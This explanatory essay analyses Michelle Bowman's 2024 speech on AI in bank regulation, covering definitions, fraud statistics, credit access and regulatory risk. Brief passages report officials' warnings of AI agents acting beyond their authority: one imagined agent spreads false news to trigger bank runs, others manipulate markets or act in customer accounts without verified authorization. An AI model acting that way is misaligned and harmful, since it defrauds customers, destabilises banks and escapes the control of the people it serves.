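# Michelle Bowman's November 2024 speech "Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System"

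## The occasion of the speech and why Bowman gave no definition of AI

*Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* is a speech on how bank regulators should treat artificial intelligence (AI). Michelle W. Bowman, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave it in Washington on 22 November 2024. She argued that AI could make banks more efficient and better at catching fraud, that existing law already covers many of its risks, and that regulators should identify gaps in the law before adding to it. She did not offer her own definition of AI and had no strong preference about which one regulators used.

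Before joining the Fed's Board of Governors in November 2018, Bowman was vice president of Farmers & Drovers Bank in Kansas from 2010 to 2017 and then the state's bank commissioner, according to *Michelle Bowman*, a biography from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. When she gave the speech in November 2024, Michael Barr ran bank supervision at the Fed as Vice Chair for Supervision. Bowman frequently opposed him on how to oversee banks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bowman Confirmed by Senate to be Fed Vice Chair for Supervision* (2025). In a footnote, she describes the views in the speech as her own and not necessarily those of her colleagues, so the speech did not commit the Fed to a position. It matters more in hindsight because she later took Barr's former post. President Trump nominated her in March 2025, the Senate confirmed her on 4 June,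 and she was sworn in on 9 June, according to the Federal Reserve's *Michelle W. Bowman sworn in as Vice Chair for Supervision* (2025).

Bowman spoke at the 27th annual symposium for Americans and Japanese on "Building the Financial System of the 21st Century." Hal Scott, a professor at Harvard Law School, started the series in 1998, when Japan's financial system was in severe trouble. His Program on International Financial Systems has organized it, at first as part of the law school. In 2017 the program announced that it would become an independent non-profit under Scott, Harvard Law School reported. The tenth symposium, in 2007, brought together 100 invitees, half from each country, for off-the-record talks, according to Harvard Law School. Bowman's speech was on the record, and the Fed published it the same day.

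### How US agencies oversee banks

A US bank gets its charter from the federal government or a state, and the charter largely determines who examines it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and examines national banks. The Federal Reserve examines state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, along with the companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, examines the other state-chartered banks. State authorities like the one Bowman led help examine the banks they charter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees the treatment of customers, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) oversees credit unions.

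In banking, regulation means writing binding rules, while supervision means examining and monitoring individual banks. Examiners rely on supervisory guidance, which sets out what the agencies expect but lacks the force of law. Much of this is based on a legal standard called safety and soundness, which requires that a bank not run its business in a way that endangers its own survival.

Software can endanger a bank, as bad loans can. Model risk is the risk of loss or bad decisions because a quantitative model is wrong or misused, as when a lender applies a formula built on homeowners' records to tenants. Third-party risk is the risk a bank takes on by relying on outside suppliers. A bank that rents an AI system from one company and runs it on another company's computers faces both kinds of risk.

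### What a definition is for

Bowman divided existing definitions of AI into those based on the algorithm and those based on the output. Under the first kind, a machine is AI if it learns and reasons in a way that simulates human intelligence. Under the second, it is AI if it performs complex tasks that people normally do. A program that approves routine payments using a long list of hand-written rules could count as AI under the second kind but not the first, because it does a clerk's work without learning.

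As an example of regulators who managed without a single definition, she cited a document from March 2021. The OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, CFPB and NCUA, in their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, put 17 questions to banks and anyone else with a view. They took care to explain what they meant by "chatbot," "structured data," "alternative data" and "training data." For AI itself they offered only a footnote, in which an "AI approach" is a tool, model, process or application that "employs AI technology in some form." This is circular. In place of a definition the agencies listed uses, such as flagging unusual transactions, informing credit decisions and analyzing legal documents. They also picked out three features that make some AI hard to manage:

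- lack of explainability, when nobody can say how the system gets from its inputs to its outputs;
- broader or more intensive use of data, which lets flaws in the data pass into the results;
- dynamic updating, when a system changes itself as new data arrive, sometimes with no person involved.

The circular definition did no harm because the request imposed no duties. A bank unsure whether its software counted as AI could write in about it anyway. The request is a poor precedent for a rule, because under a rule the same bank would need to know whether its software counted.

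Bowman asked what purpose a definition of AI would serve. In banking, she said, it tells regulators and banks which activities fall under a requirement. She allowed that other contexts might also be relevant, such as banks' suppliers or regulators' own use of AI. She had "no strong feelings" about the ideal definition and said that some version of those in circulation would probably do, as long as it set clear parameters for what it covered. She had no objection in principle to defining AI, but she thought the question could distract from the more important one of what the policy should be.

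Her caution about definitions has the form of a dilemma. Spelled out, with one or two steps that she left implicit, it runs:

1. A usable definition must make clear which activities and tools it covers.
2. The techniques and uses that go by the name of AI vary widely and keep changing.
3. A definition detailed enough to capture the variety will be unwieldy, and new techniques will soon make it obsolete.
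4. A broad definition will last longer, perhaps indefinitely, but it puts unlike things under one name.
5. Regulators who have one name for unlike things are apt to give them one policy.

If all this is right, regulators should hang their policy on something other than the word "AI."

Bowman's argument depends most on the step from a broad definition of AI to a uniform policy, which is also the step she supports least. She said that regulators had at times treated a diverse set of activities as equally risky, but she gave no example. A broad category also doesn't require a uniform policy. Safety and soundness covers nearly everything a bank does, yet by her own description supervisors try to be lighter on low-risk activities and stricter on riskier ones. A rule could likewise define AI broadly to set its scope, then vary its requirements within that scope. Bowman claimed only that a broad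 definition "carries the risk" of an undifferentiated response. That is fair, but it is as much a reason to draft rules carefully as a reason to avoid broad definitions.

### The statutory definition and three pieces of bank software

Bowman quoted only one definition of AI in full, in a footnote, and it comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), that definition applies only "in this chapter," which deals with federal research and coordination on AI, so it does not determine what counts as AI in banking. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces a closely similar definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which the Act's wording follows. President Biden adopted the Act's definition in an October 2023 executive order on AI.

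Under the statute, AI is a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." A further sentence describes such systems as using machine and human inputs to perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner," and use the model to "formulate options for information or action." Because "and" joins these steps, on a strict reading a system has to perform all of them.

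Consider a statistical credit score, of a kind that lenders have used for decades. A program goes through the records of past borrowers and finds the weights that best separate those who repaid from those who did not. In one common method, logistic regression, the estimated probability that a new applicant will default is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of missed payments, and each b is a weight that the program found. The score serves a human objective and makes a prediction that helps decide who gets a loan. If reading a credit file counts as perceiving an environment, and finding the weights counts as automated analysis, the score meets every part of the definition. So the statute covers a technology that bank examiners have long known. The OCC issued guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997 and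 withdrew it only with *Model Risk Management* (2026).

A check filter with fixed rules, by contrast, would not meet the definition. Suppose it holds any check over $5,000 that a customer deposits into an account less than 30 days old. It runs on a machine and makes decisions with real effects, which satisfies the definition's opening sentence. It doesn't satisfy the further sentence, because an employee wrote the rule and no automated analysis produced a model. If the employee had instead chosen the $5,000 and the 30 days by running a statistical program on last year's frauds, the filter would arguably be AI, even though it would hold exactly the same checks.

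A language model that summarizes reports fits the definition's opening sentence awkwardly, though nearly everyone would call it AI. The model has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its summary piece by piece, so technically it only predicts. But the bank receives a page of prose that need not forecast, recommend or decide anything. Bowman observed that this sort of output may not lead directly to any action. A lawyer could argue that the phrase "options for information" covers the model. Biden's order also supports including it, because it describes generative AI, meaning AI that produces content such as text or images, as a class of AI models, though it needed a separate definition to do so. The model therefore probably counts as AI under the definition, but showing that it does takes some argument.

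This supports part of Bowman's concern. The definition covers both a score that can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage and a tool that saves an analyst an hour, but it probably leaves out a filter that can delay a customer's access to rent money. No sensible regulator would write a single policy for everything it covers. But the exercise also weakens her suggestion that a broad definition might never go out of date. The statutory definition is very broad, yet within two years of its becoming law on 1 January 2021, there were chatbots built on language models that it covers only if its wording is read loosely.

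Using another statute's definition does not help much. The defense act in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* counts as AI, among other things, any artificial system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets." A language model easily meets this definition, since it got all its abilities by learning from data. The credit score is now the hard case, because its weights came from data, but once the bank has fixed them, the score stops improving until someone refits it.

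### Technology agnosticism

Bowman avoided the need for a definition by taking an approach she called technology agnosticism. She said regulators should stop "fixating on the technology" and look at the risks of each use case, meaning each task for which a bank uses AI. She listed three factors that may affect those risks: the scope and consequences of the use, the data it relies on, and the firm's ability to manage what could go wrong.

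These factors sort the same software in a more useful way. The credit score affects every applicant, and a mistake can mean a wrongful refusal or a bad loan. Its data may be familiar credit files or something newer, such as the cash flow through an applicant's account. A bank with its own statisticians can test the score, but a small bank that buys it from a supplier may have to rely largely on the supplier's word. The check filter can also have serious consequences for a customer, but it uses only a few data fields and any employee can read its rule. The summarizer ranks low while an analyst reads the summary beside the report. It ranks much higher if a credit committee starts to lend on the summaries alone, even though the software is the same. No definition of AI could reflect that difference, so her approach is plainly better here.

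The technology still affects the risk, even when the use case is the same. A bank could have two credit scores that use the same data on the same applicants, where one is the logistic regression above, with fixed weights, and the other is a neural network, a much more complex model with perhaps millions of weights, that updates itself every night. Federal rules require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the principal reasons or disclose the right to ask for them, and in 2021 the five agencies asked how a lender could identify those reasons when AI had made the assessment. They also pointed out that an independent review may no longer hold for a system that has since changed itself. Bowman's factors can cover these problems, because a bank is less able to manage a system that it cannot explain or that keeps changing, but examiners then have to ask about the technology. She seems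 to have accepted this, since she also wanted regulators to understand the algorithms. Her agnosticism makes most sense as indifference to the label "AI," with close attention to how a given system works.

Whether a regulator needs a definition of AI depends on the task. Enforcing most existing law doesn't require one. In the appendix to their request, the five agencies noted that some laws and regulations apply to any process or tool a financial institution uses, whether or not it involves AI. The ban on discrimination in lending, for instance, covers decisions based on a loan officer's hunch, a scorecard or a neural network. An examiner reviewing a particular system can also do without a definition, because the questions are about that system, and whether it counts as AI hardly matters.

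An agency needs a definition of AI when it addresses AI as such. If it tells banks to list their AI systems or report AI failures, or exempts AI from some requirement, each bank must be able to work out which of its systems count as AI. Measuring adoption also requires a definition. Bowman thought it useful to group AI activities together to follow broad trends, such as the speed of adoption, but a survey that counts every credit score as AI will show that banks adopted it decades ago, while one that counts only language models will show that they have barely started. An examiner can use technology agnosticism to decide how closely to look at a system, but a bank deciding whether a rule that mentions AI applies to it needs the clear parameters that Bowman herself set as a minimum condition. The agencies later drew a line by type of technology. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on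 Model Risk Management*, which it issued with the OCC and the FDIC in April 2026, excludes generative AI and agentic AI, the kind that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

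## The uses of AI she cited and the figures behind them

Bowman wanted regulators to judge AI one use at a time, and she described four uses: summarizing documents, detecting check fraud, widening access to credit, and checking the economic data behind interest-rate decisions. She gave figures only for fraud.

### Summarizing documents

The first use is summarizing unstructured data, meaning material such as reports and emails that isn't organized into database rows and columns. The AI summarizes one report, or several sources on the same topic, and an employee reads the result and decides what to do. Bowman called this one of the most common current uses but cited no survey and named no bank. She thought it could save effort without adding much risk, because a person can act as a "filter" or "reality check" on the AI's output.

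How well that works depends on what the person reads. Suppose an analyst receives a 40-page report on a company that wants a loan. The AI's summary wrongly gives the company's revenue growth as 8% and omits a lawsuit described on page 31. If the analyst looks up the growth rate, they will find the error. But nothing in the summary would lead them to look for the lawsuit. They would find it only by reading the report, in which case the summary would save hardly any time. So the bank saves the most time when the human check is weakest. Many summaries matter too little for this to be a problem, and a busy analyst without one might have skimmed past page 31 anyway. Still, an examiner should want to know what the human checker reads before treating a use as low-risk.

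Bowman also suggested the reverse, in which a person does the analysis and the AI checks it for errors or biases, but again she gave no example. This arrangement is safer because if the AI misses a mistake, the analysis is no worse than it would have been without the check, unless the person was less careful because they expected one. If the AI raises a false alarm, the person loses a few minutes.

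### Detecting check fraud

A bank typically gives its fraud tool an image of the check and facts about the account, and the software estimates how likely the check is to be fraudulent. The bank then pays the check, has an employee review it or holds the money. Bowman didn't explain how such a tool would work.

To show the size of the problem, she said that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, had received over 15,000 reports related to check fraud from February to August 2023, associated with more than $688 million. The numbers come from FinCEN's *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud* (2024) and cover only a small part of check fraud. In February 2023 FinCEN asked financial institutions to include the term "FIN-2023-MAILTHEFT" in any report about checks stolen from the mail, and it received 15,417 reports with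 that term between 27 February and 31 August. Bowman's footnote gives the study's title, which mentions mail theft, but her sentence mentions only check fraud.

FinCEN received over 680,000 filings on check fraud of all kinds in 2022. That is about 340,000 every six months, or 22 times the mail-theft count, though the periods differ. Her figure therefore greatly understates how often banks report check fraud. The $688 million is probably too high as a measure of money lost to mail theft. Bowman said that it included attempted fraud, and FinCEN also warned of duplicates, transfers between accounts, typing errors and money counted both coming in and going out. The average report involved $44,774 but the median only $14,215, so a minority of large reports makes up much of the total.

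Bowman was right that check fraud was growing, but these numbers don't show that either, since the monthly count stayed between 2,307 and 2,918. Better evidence was available in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M* (2024), which gives over 350,000 check fraud filings for 2021 and over 680,000 for 2022. Filings depend partly on how willing banks are to report, but FinCEN's request about mail theft came later, so it can't explain the jump.

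In a manual review of the reports for its study, FinCEN found that thieves had altered the stolen check in about 44% of cases, used it to make counterfeits in 26%, and signed it fraudulently in 20%. They preferred to deposit checks at cash machines or by phone, where no teller would see them. Software can check every such deposit for signs of fraud, such as a week-old account or a payee's name that looks different from the rest of the writing, but it can't detect by touch that a counterfeit is on the wrong paper, as a teller might.

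### The Treasury's "over $4 billion"

As evidence that AI works against fraud, Bowman cited the Treasury's announcement that fraud detection tools, "including machine learning AI," had prevented or recovered over $4 billion in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or classify. The Treasury broke the total into four parts:

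| What the Treasury did | Amount | Result | Machine learning named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified and prioritized high-risk transactions | $2.5 billion | Prevented | No |
| Identified Treasury check fraud faster | $1 billion | Recovered | Yes |
| Expanded risk-based screening | $500 million | Prevented | No |
| Made its payment schedule more efficient | $180 million | Prevented | No |

The Treasury credited machine learning with $1 billion, about a quarter of the total, though it may have helped with other parts. Government Executive's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* (2024) quotes a Treasury spokesperson as saying that the payment integrity office used machine learning to search large amounts of data for possible fraud schemes. The department would not give more details. CDO Magazine (2024) was less careful and attributed the whole $4 billion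 to AI. Bowman's "including" was more accurate, and she mentioned the $1 billion separately. But she described the total as fraud, when it also covers improper payments, which the government shouldn't have made or made in the wrong amount. Government Executive noted that these can be the government's own mistake.

The $1 billion concerns checks that the government issues, such as tax refunds. David Lebryk, then a senior Treasury official, described the tool in Federal News Network's *Treasury giving agencies a fighting chance to prevent fraud* (2024). It scans paper checks for anything unusual, such as a foreign address or a payee who has never received a government check before. The Treasury alerts the financial institution to suspicious checks, and the institution decides what to do. When Lebryk described the tool, the Treasury had run about 40 million checks through it.

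Bowman acknowledged that banks may face a different kind of fraud. A bigger difference is that the Treasury wrote the checks, so it has a record of every number, amount and payee. According to American Banker's *ABA unveils new tool to fight Treasury check fraud* (2025), a bank can now enter a government check's details and learn whether the Treasury issued it, whether someone has already cashed it and whether the amount matches. This lookup needs no machine learning. A bank that receives a private check written on an account at another bank usually has no such record. A model could learn from what the bank knows about its own depositor, such as the age of the account and the usual size of deposits, but the Treasury's results don't show how well it would do.

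Money the U.S. Treasury recovers can be a loss for a bank. When the Treasury announced $375 million in recoveries for fiscal 2023, it said the new process helped it recover potentially fraudulent payments "from financial institutions." If the $1 billion was recovered the same way, some of it probably came from banks that had already paid the thief. An early warning helps a bank if it can still freeze the money, but the total doesn't show how often that happened.

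It also doesn't show how many honest customers had their checks delayed. As an invented example, suppose a bank processes 10 million checks, of which one in 10,000 is fraudulent, and its software catches 90% of the fraudulent checks but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It will catch 900 fraudulent checks and flag almost 100,000 good ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged checks will be fraudulent. Any tool faces this difficulty because fraud is so rare. Lebryk said the Treasury was working to reduce false positives but gave no rate. Bowman argued that customers suffer when regulation discourages anti-fraud AI, but a fair test would also count the harm to customers whose wages a bank holds by mistake.

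There is less evidence from banks themselves. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm KPMG, 76% of institutions saw fraud-related uses as their most valuable opportunity for generative AI, according to FedPayments Improvement, a Federal Reserve site. The survey measures what banks hope for, not how much AI has saved them. Bowman's claim that AI can be a strong anti-fraud tool is plausible, but calculating the savings would require comparing banks' losses with and without it.

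The Treasury has since reported much larger totals than the one Bowman cited for fiscal 2024. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments, reported in its *Congressional Budget Justification* for fiscal 2026 that it prevented or recovered $7.5 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2024, though this total may not count the same things as Bowman's. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027 gives $11.5 billion for fiscal 2025, but a table in the same document lists that year's counts of prevented and recovered payments as pending. *About Do Not Pay*, the bureau's page on the system that agencies use to verify payees, gives $11.7 billion, which includes payments the bureau helped "identify." On either figure, the Treasury has nearly reached the $12 billion a year it hoped to prevent by 2029, a target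 Federal News Network reported in October 2024.

None of these later totals has a separate figure for machine learning, so they can't be used to update the $1 billion figure. Much of the work may be plain data matching. A new Treasury check for payments to dead people screened more than 885 million payments and flagged about 4,900, worth nearly $99 million, according to KTVU's *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals* (2026). Finding these payments depends more on a good list of who has died than on clever software. The totals are also small compared with all federal improper payments, which agencies estimated at about $186 billion for fiscal 2025, according to *Payment Integrity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

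### Widening access to credit

Some people can't get a loan because they have never borrowed before, which leaves lenders with almost no data for a conventional credit score. Alternative data is information from outside the usual credit files. Bowman's example was cash flow, the money moving in and out of a person's account.

Suppose an applicant with no credit history has received about $3,200 a month for two years, pays $1,200 in rent and spends around $1,500 on everything else. That leaves $500 a month, enough for a $200 loan payment. The lender uses the account records to estimate the chance of repayment, and a loan officer or an automated system then approves or refuses the loan. A lender could do this with a spreadsheet, but AI could also sort thousands of unlabeled transactions, for example by working out which transfers are rent, and find spending patterns that predict default.

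Bowman's evidence was a December 2019 joint statement on alternative data in lending, issued by the same five agencies that later asked the public about AI. They thought such data could help people whom mainstream lenders turn away, and they urged lenders to study consumer protection law before using it. The statement supports her view that regulators had long seen promise in alternative data. It doesn't show that AI has widened access to credit, and Bowman said only that it "could." She spoke of both the "unbanked," who have no bank account, and the "underbanked," who have one but also rely on services such as check cashers. Account records can help the underbanked far more than the unbanked, but they can also hurt an applicant whose income turns out to be irregular.

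She said this use raised more substantial legal compliance challenges than others because it affects credit decisions about individual customers more directly. Account records are also unusually revealing. Donations can indicate a person's religion, and money transfers can indicate their country of origin. Fair lending law bars lenders from holding either against an applicant, but a model built to find any pattern that predicts default may use such clues even if no one at the bank intends it to.

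Bowman, by then Vice Chair for Supervision, returned to the subject on 14 July 2026 in a video address to a Fed conference on financial inclusion. The passage on credit in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* (Bowman, 2026) is almost word for word the one from 2024, with the same legal caution and the same citation to the 2019 statement. Her additions were mostly about supervision. She said that smaller banks have fewer resources and that supervisory guidance shouldn't keep them from adopting new technology. She still offered no figures on borrowers who had gained credit through AI.

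Two months later, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) reported some mixed evidence on bank lending in *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Banks that use AI more intensively tend to have higher returns on assets but also a higher share of problem loans. Greater use of AI is also associated with a decline in small business lending as a share of a bank's loans. Spiegel and colleagues suggest that AI helps banks process hard data, such as credit scores and financial statements, and that banks then make fewer of the small business loans that depend on personal relationships. More problem loans could mean that banks are reaching riskier borrowers, as Bowman hoped, or judging borrowers badly. The findings are correlations, and small firms aren't the consumers she had in mind, but the results are a reason to doubt that better data processing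 widens access to credit for everyone.

### Checking economic data

The last use of AI Bowman suggested was for the Fed itself. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, relies on statistics that agencies often revise after publication. She suggested that AI might check their reliability. It could take the first estimate, perhaps with other data, and produce a warning or a corrected estimate for the committee to weigh. She introduced this suggestion, her most tentative, with "perhaps." Her only citation was to one of her own earlier speeches, for the point that revisions call for caution.

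Agencies revise some figures because survey answers arrive late, and AI can't read those answers in advance. It could still learn that first estimates tend to be too high in certain conditions, or compare them with faster sources such as card spending. This would be easier to test than her other proposals, because the Fed could record the AI's prediction of each revision and check whether it was more accurate than a simple forecast of no change. A more recent Fed project is meant to help AI read published figures rather than improve the figures themselves. *Fed adapting data tools for AI bots* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Governor Christopher Waller announced a protocol to help AI agents interpret and cite data from the Fed's public databases accurately.

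Bowman mentioned customer service only once, in a list of benefits that over-regulation could prevent, and gave no example. An example would have been useful because a chatbot that answers customers directly lacks the safeguard she relied on for summaries, where an employee reads the output first.

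## The risks she named, from too little regulation and from too much

Bowman named five risks of AI itself, including hallucinations, such as a chatbot's wrong answers. She gave each only a sentence or two, apart from passing mentions of cyber risk and fraud.

| Risk | What Bowman said about it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Some generative AI produces nonsense or errors, in some cases without significant harm | Two sentences |
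| Cyberattacks and fraud | AI can affect a bank's resilience as tools for committing and fighting fraud spread | One sentence |
| Outside suppliers | AI often depends on cloud companies, licensed models and the firms that run banks' core software | One sentence |
| Model and data problems | AI can pose model risk, along with concerns about managing data | One sentence |
| Unmonitored systems | Badly managed AI can have unintended results and harm customers | One sentence |

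The list is short partly because she thought existing rules already covered many of these risks. Her only example of a hallucination was a harmless one that someone discovers during testing. Michael Hsu, then Acting Comptroller of the Currency, had described a harmful one in a June 2024 speech, *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*. After his grandmother died, a man asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him to book a flight and claim a refund within 90 days, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but a Canadian tribunal ruled against it.

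Hsu found the ruling straightforward, but he was troubled that the company running the underlying language model could fix such a fault far more easily than the airline could. A bank that uses a supplier's language model is in the same position as the airline, so hallucinations and dependence on suppliers, which Bowman mentioned separately, can be a single problem.

### What she left out

An examiner can look for every risk in the table at a single bank, but other risks appear only when many firms act alike. Barr described one of these the day before Bowman's speech, at a Washington symposium that FinRegLab, a nonprofit that researches financial technology, had scheduled for 21 November (*AI Symposium in Financial Services Announces Speakers*, 2024). He said that if firms everywhere rely on a handful of similar generative AI models, they may start to herd, all buying or selling the same things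 at once. His remarks appear in an American Banker opinion column, *Bank regulators have concepts of a plan to deal with AI*. He thought the danger was greatest when the models act quickly and with no person involved.

Suppose ten banks each use a trading model that has a 5% chance of badly misreading the news in a crisis. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion. If all ten banks rent the same model, the chance is 5%. With real models, the chance would be somewhere in between. But an examiner who examines each bank separately would find a 5% risk at each one in either case.

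Herding is a problem for Bowman's approach as well as her list. She called grouping AI activities together an "inefficient" way to address regulatory concerns, such as financial stability. But grouping would help with herding, because regulators can detect it only by looking at many firms together. Bowman did want agencies to coordinate on "broader financial stability risks," but she didn't name any.

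Barr has since added to his list of risks. *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which he gave in Milan on 16 November, was the fourth speech he had devoted entirely to AI in a year. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, that AI could reinforce bias in consumer lending, and that attackers or even rogue AI agents could exploit weaknesses in the financial system's defenses.

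Barr also thought that AI agents working for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs. A bank lends out much of the money that its customers are free to withdraw, which works as long as they don't all want it at once. Someone who hears that their bank is in trouble may wait until morning to move their savings, or never get around to it. In remarks reported by EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr explained that an agent could spot signs of strain, or a better interest rate elsewhere, and move the money automatically. This could cause a run even if every agent worked as intended.

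Much of this is still a forecast. Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, but that major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorization the banks could verify. Bowman could not fairly be expected to have foreseen that in detail in 2024, though the general danger was already known. In his June 2024 speech, Hsu imagined an agent told to maximize stock returns. It learns that bank runs coincide with market crashes, bets against the shares of several banks, and spreads bad news to start runs on them.

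### The "façade of safety"

Bowman spent more of her speech on the danger of too much regulation than on too little. Her argument depends on the regulatory perimeter, the line between firms under federal banking regulation and those under other regimes, such as state-licensed money transmitters. She argued that strict rules deter banks from using AI and can push the activity across that line to firms that face less scrutiny. The risk can then return to the banks, in which case strict rules may provide only a "façade of safety."

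Strict rules plausibly deter banks, but Bowman supported the claim only with a general remark that inertia makes regulators prefer what they know. Bankers have since made similar complaints. In its *AI Roundtable Readout* (May 2026), the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of US financial regulators, reported that participants in a discussion had mentioned regulatory uncertainty about AI tools for cybersecurity. That is a different complaint from strictness, since a strict rule can be clear. The banking lobby group BPI asked the White House to spare lower-risk models from overly burdensome independent validation, PYMNTS reported, though a lobby group for banks can be expected to ask for lighter rules.

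Hsu's June 2024 speech has a better example. A bank's chief executive told him that an AI system could safely offer credit to a significant portion of the people the bank's standard methods had refused a credit card. But nobody could easily explain the system's decisions, so the bank might have struggled to give rejected applicants the reasons the law requires. Here a rule hindered a use of AI that Bowman favored. But the same rule protects the people the AI would refuse, so a rule isn't necessarily too strict just because it deters banks.

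Bowman said that strictness could push activities out of the banking system or prevent the use of AI altogether. Only the first outcome could create the hidden risk she described. She named no AI activity that had moved outside the regulatory perimeter, though some could. For example, someone a bank turns down can apply to an online lender that isn't a bank. But if a bank stops using AI to screen deposited checks, no money transmitter will screen them instead, and more bad checks will get through. When nobody uses the AI, customers lose its benefits, which is a separate objection to strict rules.

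Firms outside the perimeter face less scrutiny in at least one respect, because federal bank examiners don't check whether they are run safely and soundly. But states license and supervise money transmitters and many lenders, state attorneys general can act against firms that harm residents, and the federal ban on lending discrimination covers lenders that aren't banks. Hsu's account of cryptocurrency firms supports Bowman on this point. He noted "shocking lapses of risk management and controls" at some of the most prominent firms that went bankrupt in 2022, including the exchange FTX.

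Her claim that risk can return to the banks is the easiest to accept. Banks form partnerships with outside firms and buy software from them. PYMNTS reported Hsu's concern that when several firms with different incentives are involved in a payment, it can become unclear who is supposed to watch for risks. Risk can also return through agents like those that banks found in customers' accounts. But strict banking rules probably didn't push those agents out of banks. Customers or criminals presumably got them from technology companies, and would have done so however lenient the Fed had been. If so, some outside risk will reach banks whether or not their rules are relaxed.

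Whether strict rules backfire depends on how much activity moves to firms outside them. Suppose that under loose rules banks would lose $100 million a year on some kind of AI-assisted lending. Strict rules halve the banks' losses on each loan, but firms outside the rules lose twice as much per loan as loosely regulated banks would. If a fifth of the lending moves, banks and outside firms lose $40 million each, so total losses still fall to $80 million. If half moves, banks lose only $25 million, but outside firms lose $100 million, so total losses rise to $125 million even though the banks look safer. In this example, strict rules increase total losses once more than a third of the lending moves. Bowman did not estimate how much would move, and said only that strictness "may" have this effect.

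If outside firms get too little scrutiny, the obvious alternative is to give them more. Comparable rules on both sides of the regulatory perimeter would remove much of the incentive to cross it. Bowman did not discuss this option. Hsu, speaking about payments, wanted to make sure that "the playing field is level." In Britain, a parliamentary committee is similarly pressing the government to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under financial oversight before the end of 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

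Extending the rules to nonbanks has drawbacks. The Fed couldn't do it alone, because states and other agencies oversee many of these firms. Rules designed to protect depositors may make little sense for a company that has none, and some firms would redesign their products to avoid the new rules. Extending the rules would still address the façade problem more directly than lighter rules for banks. It would not address Bowman's other objection, that excessive caution deprives people of useful AI, because rules that treat banks and nonbanks equally can still be too strict.

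### Hsu's case against too much leeway

The program from FinRegLab (2024) lists Hsu at the same symposium as Barr, in a conversation about bank supervision with the organization's chief executive. American Banker's *Fed's Bowman* summarized him as warning regulators against giving financial firms too much leeway to explore uses of AI, but his own words were narrower. He was discussing the regulatory "sandbox," an arrangement in which a firm can test a product with less fear of punishment. He did not want a bank to get permission and then, when something went wrong, say, "No, you told me it would be OK." He preferred "co-learning," in which regulators stay closely involved while banks develop their AI.

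Hsu had explained his reasons more fully in June. He worried about competition between banks, whereas Bowman blamed regulators' inertia. In his view, each bank fears being left behind, so growth outpaces controls, and nobody can tell at the time when a useful innovation has become dangerous. He cited derivatives before the 2008 crisis and cryptocurrency before the crash of 2022.

Hsu proposed that banks decide in advance where to pause. He said AI tends to pass through three phases, in which it first gives people information, then helps them act, and finally acts for them. Software for check fraud, for example, might first flag a suspicious check, then recommend a hold for an employee to approve, and finally hold the money itself. He proposed a "gate" between phases, which a bank should open only when it has proper controls and has settled who is accountable.

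The gates fit well with Bowman's wish to judge each use by its risks, and they add a factor her list lacks: how much the software does without a person. American Banker's columnist thought the regulators' views "aren't really incompatible." That is mostly right, but Hsu wanted banks to wait until their controls were ready, while Bowman wanted regulators to wait until they had found a gap in the rules. Hsu's history also leaves out technologies that banks adopted quickly without disaster, so it can't show how often haste ends badly.

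He has since moved closer to Bowman on speed. In a September 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), written after he left office, he argued that banks had lost more by adopting digital technology too slowly than they would have by moving too fast. He thought the point at which waiting to adopt AI becomes imprudent "may be now." But he also argued that generative AI doesn't fit neatly into existing risk management because it is a model, software and an outside company's service all at once. Barr was more worried about leniency, and in November 2025 he feared that the United States would "lower our guardrails" too far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025).

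### Cyber risk after Mythos

Bowman's sentence on cyber resilience in 2024 was mostly about fraud tools. She was much more specific on 27 April 2026, in remarks to an FSOC roundtable that the Fed published on 1 May under the same title as the earlier speech. Her example was Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that finds weaknesses in software. A bank can use such a model to find and repair a flaw, but a criminal can use it to find the same flaw and break in, so much depends on who finds it first. Bowman said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos, and that the Treasury Secretary and the Fed chair had met with the largest banks in April to discuss it.

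Judging AI by what banks do with it misses some risks, since criminals can use Mythos against a bank that has no AI at all. Regulators therefore have to follow the technology itself. Bowman wanted them to start by keeping up with new developments, coordinating across government and telling banks about new risks. She announced no new cybersecurity requirements.

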